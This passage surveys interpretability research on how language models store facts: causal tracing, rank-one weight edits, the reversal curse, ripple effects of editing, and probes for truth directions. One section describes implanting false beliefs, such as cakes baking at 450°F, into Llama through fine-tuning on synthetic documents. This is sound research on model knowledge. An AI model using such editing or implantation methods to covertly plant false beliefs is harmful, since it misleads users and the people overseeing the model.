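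3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one token and layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information that matters for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts tested on GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only the feed-forward layers' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

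Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store facts about the subject, and tested this by trying to rewrite one. Their method treats the whole pattern of match strengths as a single key, *k*, which the layer's second matrix, *W*, turns into an output, *Wk*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a researcher records the tower's usual pattern, *k*\*. She then searches for an output, *v*\*, that would make the network complete the prompt with "Rome" without changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, she replaces *W* with

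*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* summarises which patterns are common in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to disturb other memories as little as possible. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

For example, suppose the pattern for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), which produces (2, 0), or "Paris", and the pattern for the Colosseum is (0, 1), which produces (0, 2), or "Rome". If *C* has no effect and we set *v*\* to (0, 2), the edited matrix gives "Rome" for the tower and still gives "Rome" for the Colosseum. But the output for a third monument with the pattern (0.5, 0.5) would also change, from (1, 1) to (0, 2). An edit leaves the outputs for other subjects nearly unchanged only if their patterns overlap little with the edited one.

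In practice the overlap seems to be fairly small. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96% of reworded prompts. They also tested prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. The true answer was more probable in 75% of these prompts, compared with 78% before the edits. When they inserted the false facts through ordinary training instead, that figure fell to 40%.

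The edits also affected text that only implied the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the network wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit didn't cause the network to place another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. Changing one stored sentence wouldn't normally affect related text in this way, though the edits also fail to change much that a person would infer from the new fact.

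### Where tracing points and where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. Tracing suggested that many of these facts were outside the layers that researchers usually edit. Yet in every tested layer except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

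The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the experiment, including erasing and strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation.

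One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if layers 16 to 20 supply "Paris", an edit at layer 6 might add enough "Rome" to outweigh them. The weights that produced "Paris" would still be there. Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think tracing is informative about where activations carry a fact, but they treat where best to change the answer as a separate question.

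The location of a fact may also depend on the type of network. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, while facts are more concentrated in the attention layers of Qwen-based language models.

### Relations as linear maps

Even if many layers contribute to the facts at "Tower", the last step could be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one formula could turn any subject into its object. Let *s* be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and *o* the final vector from which the network reads its answer. For a relation *r*, such as "plays the instrument", they tried

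*o* ≈ *W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ

with the same matrix *W*ᵣ and vector *b*ᵣ for every musician. They estimated both from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in *s* affect *o*, and scaled the matrix up to correct for an underestimate. They then applied the formula to new subjects and compared its top word with the network's.

They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, using only facts that the network got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the network's answer for most subjects. The formula did badly on others, such as the chief executives of companies, even though the network could answer those questions. It also did much worse when they applied it to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added anything. Adding one fixed vector to every subject, like the step from France to Paris that Williams discusses, was less accurate than the full formula.

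Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a more recent network, OLMo-3-7B, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. Linear formulas matched the network's answers 87.5% of the time for capitals of countries but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. To find out why, they gave the network prompts such as "France is known for" and estimated how strongly the subject alone favoured each possible word. Although this measure ignores the relation, it predicted fairly well which relations a formula would fit (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). Linear formulas therefore seem to work mainly when the answer is already prominent in the network's representation of the subject.

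However, high scores can be misleading, partly because these studies compare only the first token of each answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the network where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them, so a formula that always produced "University" would have done well. They also cite Merullo and colleagues' finding that the formulas fit better when the subject and object often occur together in the training text, so a formula could partly be recovering word associations.

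Theorists have proposed two ways a network could store facts like these. Geva and Meng describe the weights as a memory in which the network looks things up. In the other account, the subject's vector is already a sum of its attributes, and a small feed-forward part uses the relation to select one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the idea of a sum with probes that rank possible answers. Their scores ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. A probe that always ranked the right answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. Rohweder and colleagues think both accounts could be true of the same network. Early layers would look up attributes and add them to the vector, and the network would then use the relation to select among them.

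### Several weak routes to one answer

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several routes from "Tower" to the final position, rather than the single one described so far, in Pythia-2.8b, a network with 2.8 billion weights. A network's final scores are approximately a sum of what each component adds to the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much a given attention head raises the score of "Italy" and how much of that contribution came from each token.

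When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend mostly to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend mostly to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries. "Italy" gets the highest total because it is the word whose score all of these components raise. To use invented numbers, if one component adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome" and another adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", each alone would leave a tie, but together they give "Italy" 4 and the other two words 2 each.

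Heads that read the subject can add attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raised the score of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it helps explain why irrelevant facts about a subject often appear among a network's top ten or so candidates. They found similar mechanisms in other networks, but their preliminary results suggest that the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject in larger networks.

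### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers from features that people could label, then traced how these features affected one another.

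Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that make names of capitals more likely outputs, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, taken from another prompt. The network then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network used the state as an intermediate step. But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so an association between the two cities may also contribute to the answer.

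The method has two important limits: the substitute only approximates the network, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. The researchers said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among these successes.

### A proposition, a row or a step?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, regard a learned link between Michael Jordan and basketball as a modest kind of understanding. In their view, it connects two concepts and is more than a likely string of words. They reserve a higher grade of understanding for networks that replace many memorised facts with a general rule. The edits support the claim that such links connect concepts, since changing Curie's field affected sentences with quite different wording. Whether such a link amounts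 to a belief in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's sense depends partly on whether it is discrete and can be causally active on its own.

The rank-one edit is close to the experiment that could have undermined the argument about Network A, because it reverses one answer and preserves most of the others. But if edits override facts without replacing them, they show only that researchers can add a separate item to a network. The facts it learned in training could still be spread across weights that also store many others. A stronger test would remove one of those facts and show that the network had lost it, rather than merely suppressed it, while neighbouring facts remained.

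Causal activity is also a matter of degree. Restoring activations at "Needle" can bring back "Seattle", but these activations carry many facts about the Space Needle, so the result doesn't isolate the fact about its location. On the ordinary view of belief, someone asked for Michael Jordan's country can answer without using their belief about his sport. In Pythia, the association with basketball still affects the scores, though other contributions usually outweigh it. The Texas features in Claude are closer to what Ramsey and colleagues wanted, because they have identifiable content and replacing them changes the answer in the expected way. But because there is also a direct path from Dallas, the network may be inferring the answer and recalling it at the same time.

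The relations that fit a linear formula suggest a table in which each subject has a row and each relation has a column. The early layers fill in the row, and *W*ᵣ selects the column. Each cell expresses a proposition if the columns are distinct. For a musician who was born in one city and died in another, the row has to record which city is the birthplace and which is the place of death, and a collection of associated words would not do that. Researchers could test this by checking whether the formulas for the two relations give the right cities for such people.

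The comparison to a table is weaker for facts such as who someone's father is or who runs a company, because no simple formula recovers the network's answer from the subject. These facts seem to depend more on what later layers compute, so recalling them is more like carrying out a step in a procedure than reading a cell in a table. Where the comparison does fit, the table is organized by subject, so a network could find Paris in the row for the Eiffel Tower but have no comparable way to find the tower starting from Paris.

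## What happens when a fact is reversed, edited or added?

Researchers have tested whether recall works in only one direction by teaching a network facts in one order and asking about them in the other.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) continued GPT-3's training on a small set of new texts, a process called fine-tuning. The texts gave invented people unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Facts about 30 more people appeared in both orders, to help the network learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

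The largest version of GPT-3 did well only in the order it had trained on. When the description had come first in training, the network produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, it produced the description from the name 50% of the time but never the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger networks, other training settings and a set of 40,000 documents didn't improve results in the reverse order.

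When the sentence stating a fact was in the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts after three worked examples. It could work out that B is A from a sentence saying that A is B, as long as it could attend to the sentence. Training on the sentence left nothing in the weights that the model could use in the same way.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is. When given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues didn't know which texts GPT-4 had trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But versions of Llama without that privacy training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

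### What the failure counts against

The sentence about Daphne Barrington and its reversal express the same proposition, at least on the possible-worlds view. A network that could retrieve this proposition from either the name or the description would answer both questions, so the failure counts against that form of storage. But the network might still store the proposition in a form it can retrieve from only one of them. A telephone directory similarly records who has which number but lists the numbers under people's names. Someone who has only a number could still read the whole directory, whereas a network has no obvious way to search its own weights.

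The result is weaker evidence about structural models, because nobody can work out who directed a film from positions on a map, so there was no reason to expect such a model here. The questions also differ in form. "Is Marseille south of Lyon?" names both cities, so a program with a table of latitudes only has to look up two numbers. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" and "Which city is at 45.8 degrees north?" each leave out a name. A program that could look up latitudes by name, but not names by latitude, would fail the last question even if it had a good map. Researchers testing for a map should therefore supply both names when they reverse a comparison.

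### Why training works in one direction

When a network trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, its weights change so that the description becomes more probable after the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that this doesn't directly make the name more probable after the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about the film to the network's representation of Daphne without adding information about Daphne to its representation of the film. This fits the evidence that early layers gather facts at the subject's last token.

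Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer fails in this way. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar sentences, the model links Bob to Alice no more strongly than to anyone else's wife. Their remedy is to add training sentences that seem useless, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob".

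A small table shows why this could work. It leaves out the words for the relation, which the full proof includes. Each number measures how strongly the name on the left raises the score of the name at the top.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | ? | 1 |

The sentence about the husband requires the 1 at the top right, and the two added sentences require the other 1s. Among tables that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows follow a simple pattern. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, if the empty cell is filled with 0. It is 2, the lowest possible value, if the cell is filled with 1, so the network learns a link from Bob to Alice that none of the sentences stated. Without the added sentences, only the top right cell has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when all the other cells are 0.

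The proof idealises "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In an ordinary pretrained network with a billion weights, the added sentences raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to as much as 50%. Training from left to right therefore doesn't have to produce one-way recall.

### Two directions, two entries

Other remedies change the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a network with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained networks on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact.

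Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what such remedies change inside a network. They compared two kinds of fill-in-the-blank training. In one, the network predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In the other, it still predicts words from left to right, but a copy with a blank comes before each complete sentence. The test facts included made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and facts about invented celebrities.

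Ordinary training produced almost no correct reversals. Training a model to fill in blanks using the words on both sides gave 60% for the comparisons and 86% for the celebrities, while the left-to-right version of this training gave 17% and 45%. These scores depended on training the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for. When the blanks never covered that name, every score fell to 0%.

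Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations just before the network answered the forward question and the reversed one, and found them far apart. In the left-to-right network, a probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between unrelated facts. The activations must differ somewhat because the network is about to output different words, but the researchers argue that a shared representation should at least bring the two directions closer together than unrelated facts. They conclude that the networks probably stored two separate entries, one for each direction, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link.

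A network that passes a reversal test may therefore just have a longer list. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the original failure to a problem with binding, the linking of items into one fact. It argues that networks learn inconsistent and entangled representations of the concepts they need to link. If a network represents Daphne Barrington one way when her name comes first and another when it comes last, it lacks role-filler independence, a feature of a sentence-like format.

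There is also some evidence against the idea that networks store facts only as a list. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that networks usually generalise more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from facts they were fine-tuned on, but that fine-tuned networks can sometimes reverse facts that belong to a larger structure of knowledge.

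### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

After the rank-one edit, a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Chalmers notes that it also outputs advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". He adds that the edited fact seems fragile and dependent on the prompt, and that the method seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since it handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A proposition is supposed to be the same in English and French, so he doubts that the method reveals a robust representation of one.

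Like the edit to Pierre Curie's field, this edit changed more than a single sentence in a list. The failure with "Rome has a tower called" resembles the reversal results, since the edit changes what a layer supplies for the tower but not what it supplies for Rome. But if edits override facts without replacing them, some of this fragility may come from the editing method. A fact that the network learned from thousands of texts could depend less on wording.

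Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far edits spread to related facts. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the rank-one edit's average scores on GPT-2 for four kinds of test. The scores include only edits that worked and questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit.

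| What should be true after the edit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nicholas also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| Answers about the professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 37.9% |
| Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 37.7% |
| Unrelated facts about Prince, such as who his mother is, stay the same | 37.6% |

Edits carried over much better to other names for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Averaged over all tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%.

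The first three rows count against a map-like store in which one change updates everything that depends on it. The last row is a problem for a list too, because changing one entry on a list shouldn't affect who Prince's mother is. The types of error are also evidence against a list. If the edit had changed only one statement, the network would have kept giving its old answers to related questions, but old answers made up only 20% to 27% of the rank-one edit's failures in three networks. In the other failures, the network gave no definite answer or a wrong or irrelevant one.

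*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between a network's internal vectors. An edit may spread to facts with similar vectors, whether or not those facts follow from the edited one, much as the edit in the earlier example changed the answer for a third monument. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, for instance in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

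Cohen and colleagues got better results when they left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this beat the rank-one edit by 29 percentage points. As with reversal, the network could draw many of the right conclusions from a fact stated in the prompt.

The right conclusion isn't always clear, though. Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken there. A person who heard only that the border had moved might reasonably think that Romans still spoke Italian.

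### Teaching a fact through thousands of documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false facts as it treats true ones. One of their 24 facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared persuasive prompts, a newer editing method called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the fine-tuning, another language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other texts that assumed the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

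The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. For the cake example, Llama had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompts and synthetic documents both worked for most facts, but AlphaEdit did poorly.

To test robustness, the researchers told Llama that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in texts that repeated the false fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. Llama often gave up false facts stated in a prompt but kept most of those it had learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training a network on documents with the relevant fact stated in its prompt. This worked better than a prompt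 alone, but the network still gave up the fact when challenged repeatedly.

Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then used them to test whether a model represents implanted falsehoods the way it represents true statements. After the model was trained on documents asserting the falsehoods, the probes classified most of the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Stating the falsehoods in a prompt had a similar effect, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that an implanted claim will survive a challenge.

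In a stricter test, the researchers used a probe to look for any direction in activation space that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They had also implanted true facts, to make sure that the probe wasn't just detecting recent training. The probe could separate most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Even where it succeeded, it may have relied partly on the documents' unusual wording, which wouldn't mean that the network disbelieved the falsehoods.

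The indirect effects look like changes to a structural model, because answers several steps away change too. But each set of documents was based on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true, including supporting reasons and possible implications. The training may therefore have supplied many of the related statements directly, as separate propositions. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of the description, which fits this explanation. The explanation is less convincing for remote effects, such as when training on a false law of gravity changed Llama's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

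Llama used that law, under which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, to solve physics problems, but it correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A list could contain both the true law and the false one, with the wording of the question determining which the network retrieves. A single model of how gravity works could produce both answers only if the network sometimes didn't use it.

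### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and other cities. They wanted the model to learn which city each code name stood for, but the training data never stated this. One example put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Almost all the named cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the code-named city, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometres.

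When asked which city a code name stood for, the network answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also did well on questions that required a further step. When it had to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, normally narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third leaves only one. The network therefore had to combine several examples and connect the result with what it had already learned about Paris. A map would be a natural way to do this. Training would adjust the code name's position until the predicted distances fitted, which would place it close to Paris. A list of distances alone wouldn't produce the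 name, because it doesn't include the fact that City 50337 is Paris.

Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt didn't work, at least when the network had to answer without writing out its reasoning. This is the opposite of the pattern for reversal. Treutlein and colleagues take the failure as evidence that the network inferred the cities during training, rather than by recalling the examples when asked.

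But there are other explanations. Every training example and question came with an instruction saying that the code names stood for real cities, so the network didn't have to infer this. It also favoured famous cities, naming Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could have worked out a rough region and then output the best-known city there.

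Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have already learned many distances from Paris and matched the new figures to them. Because of the random errors, the matches could only be approximate. This would be inference from stored statements and wouldn't require a shared space in which every city has a position. The network was also worse at predicting distances to cities within 2,000 kilometres, which is surprising if it had placed City 50337 at Paris on a map. Treutlein and colleagues think it had trouble outputting distances shorter than those it was trained on.

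One could test these explanations by giving a network distances for a city that no point on the globe satisfies, such as 1,000 kilometres from both Lagos and Tokyo. A network that stored the distances as a list could reproduce both, but one that gave the city a single position would have to get at least one badly wrong.

The same researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as *x* + 14, that were given meaningless names. The model could then work out the input from an output, although it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. They suggest that it avoided the usual reversal failure because it had learned a simple rule and could already invert such rules. A film and its director aren't linked by a rule of that kind.

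## Do language models mark statements as true or false?

The probes that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted falsehoods rely on the idea that a language model's activations contain a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate whatever their subject. The activations for "Lyon is north of Marseille" would fall on one side, and those for "Marseille is north of Lyon" would fall on the other. Researchers have argued about this idea since 2022.

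A truth direction in a network suggests that the network classifies propositions as true or false, but whether it does depends on what the direction tracks and how the network separates true statements from false ones.

### Finding a direction with labels

The simplest method needs statements that people have already labelled as true or false. A researcher runs each one through the network and records the residual stream at the final full stop. She then averages the activations for the true statements (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻), and subtracts:

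θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify a new statement with activations *x*, she calculates θ·(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the average of all the activations. If the result is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true.

Suppose each statement's activations are just two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for the true statements and (2, 2) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and *m* is (3, 2). A new statement at (3.5, 5) scores (2 × 0.5) + (0 × 3) = 1, so the probe classifies it as true. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for true and false statements.

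In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prefer this method to logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the boundary to reduce the interference. This can improve the classification, but the resulting direction may not be the one the network uses.

### Finding one without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would work even when nobody knew the right answers. They worried that networks trained on human text would repeat human errors, and that networks trained on human ratings would make errors raters couldn't detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

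1. The researcher turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
2. She records the network's activations for both. From each she subtracts the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. She trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability, *p*, of being true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

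(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the lower probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect loss of 0, rather than 0.25, by giving 0.5 to everything.

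A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the more accurate one.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports tests of six language models on ten sets of questions, some about matters of fact and others about the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles and the endings of stories. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

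Burns and colleagues also began prompts with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one network, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a network's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. But beginning prompts with correct answers affected the networks' behaviour similarly, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar rather than because it was imitating the errors.

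### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can make the loss small by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, rather than truth. For example, a probe could detect only whether a question mentions an animal. For "Are cats mammals?", it would give a probability of 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". For "Is Lyon north of Marseille?", it would give 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". In each case the loss is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 and the lower one is 0.

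The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion weights. They asked it whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt as a distraction. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In a substantial number of runs, contrast-consistent search perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

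In a more realistic version, the prompts described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A network trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In a third experiment, the task was to classify texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's views in general without giving her answers. For texts about companies, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

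The activations still contained some information about the reviews' sentiment, but the distractions were more prominent. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the method than against the existence of a truth direction. Burns and colleagues had found that a simpler method was almost as accurate, at 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. The consistency requirement may therefore have contributed little to the original results.

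### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark used simple statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They first looked for where LLaMA-2 processes a statement's truth. They took a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The activations that affected the answer were at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They studied the group at the end of the statement, where the network has processed the whole statement.

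In the two larger versions of LLaMA-2, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on translations such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". Number comparisons and translations share little apart from being true or false, so this is some of the best evidence for a general truth direction. In the 13-billion-weight version, though, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, so a probe trained on only one type of comparison would have failed on the other.

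A probe could also succeed by detecting likely text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2 gave it was 0.95 for the Spanish translations. It was −0.89 for their negations, because "not" has little effect on the network's predictions of the next word. After "The city of Paris is not in", it still gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on non-factual text with likely and unlikely endings. It did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false, so their truth probes must have detected something other than likelihood.

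They then shifted the activations at the end of Spanish translations and asked the network to label each statement. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the network labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. Each direction is a difference of means.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
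|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions clearly affect the output. But the direction for likely text also had large effects, and in the smaller network it worked better than the direction from numbers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated in these translations. Shifting the activations for negated translations would be a better test, since truth and likelihood are not so closely correlated there.

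### What happens to "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that one set of truth probes failed on negated sentences. To explain this, Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that there are two truth directions instead of one, a general direction and one that depends on whether the sentence contains "not" (described in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). The signs show which way each statement moves the activations.

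| Statement | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | + | − |
| Paris is not in France (false) | − | + |

The two columns are identical for statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those will normally use a mixture of both directions. For negated statements, the directions pull the probe opposite ways. If they are at right angles and have strengths *g* and *q*, a difference-of-means probe gives a true negated statement a score proportional to

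*g*² − *q*²

If the polarity-dependent direction is stronger, the score is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on that kind of sentence from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they got about 0 on the negations. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent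 one, and the probes began to work on negations too.

The polarity-dependent column has a plus wherever the sentence pairs Paris with France. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some apparent truth directions may track this kind of close association. A phrase counter could detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together, but it would need more than counts to handle the way "not" changes whether the sentence is true. One interpretation is that Llama first detects whether the city and the country match, then accounts for the negation a few layers later.

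### Instructions and counting

Most of these experiments gave the network a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, this gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the one for bare statements. Several differently worded instructions gave directions similar to one another. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction returned to roughly the one for bare statements. One would expect this if a probe at "Answer:" partly detects whether the network is about to agree or disagree.

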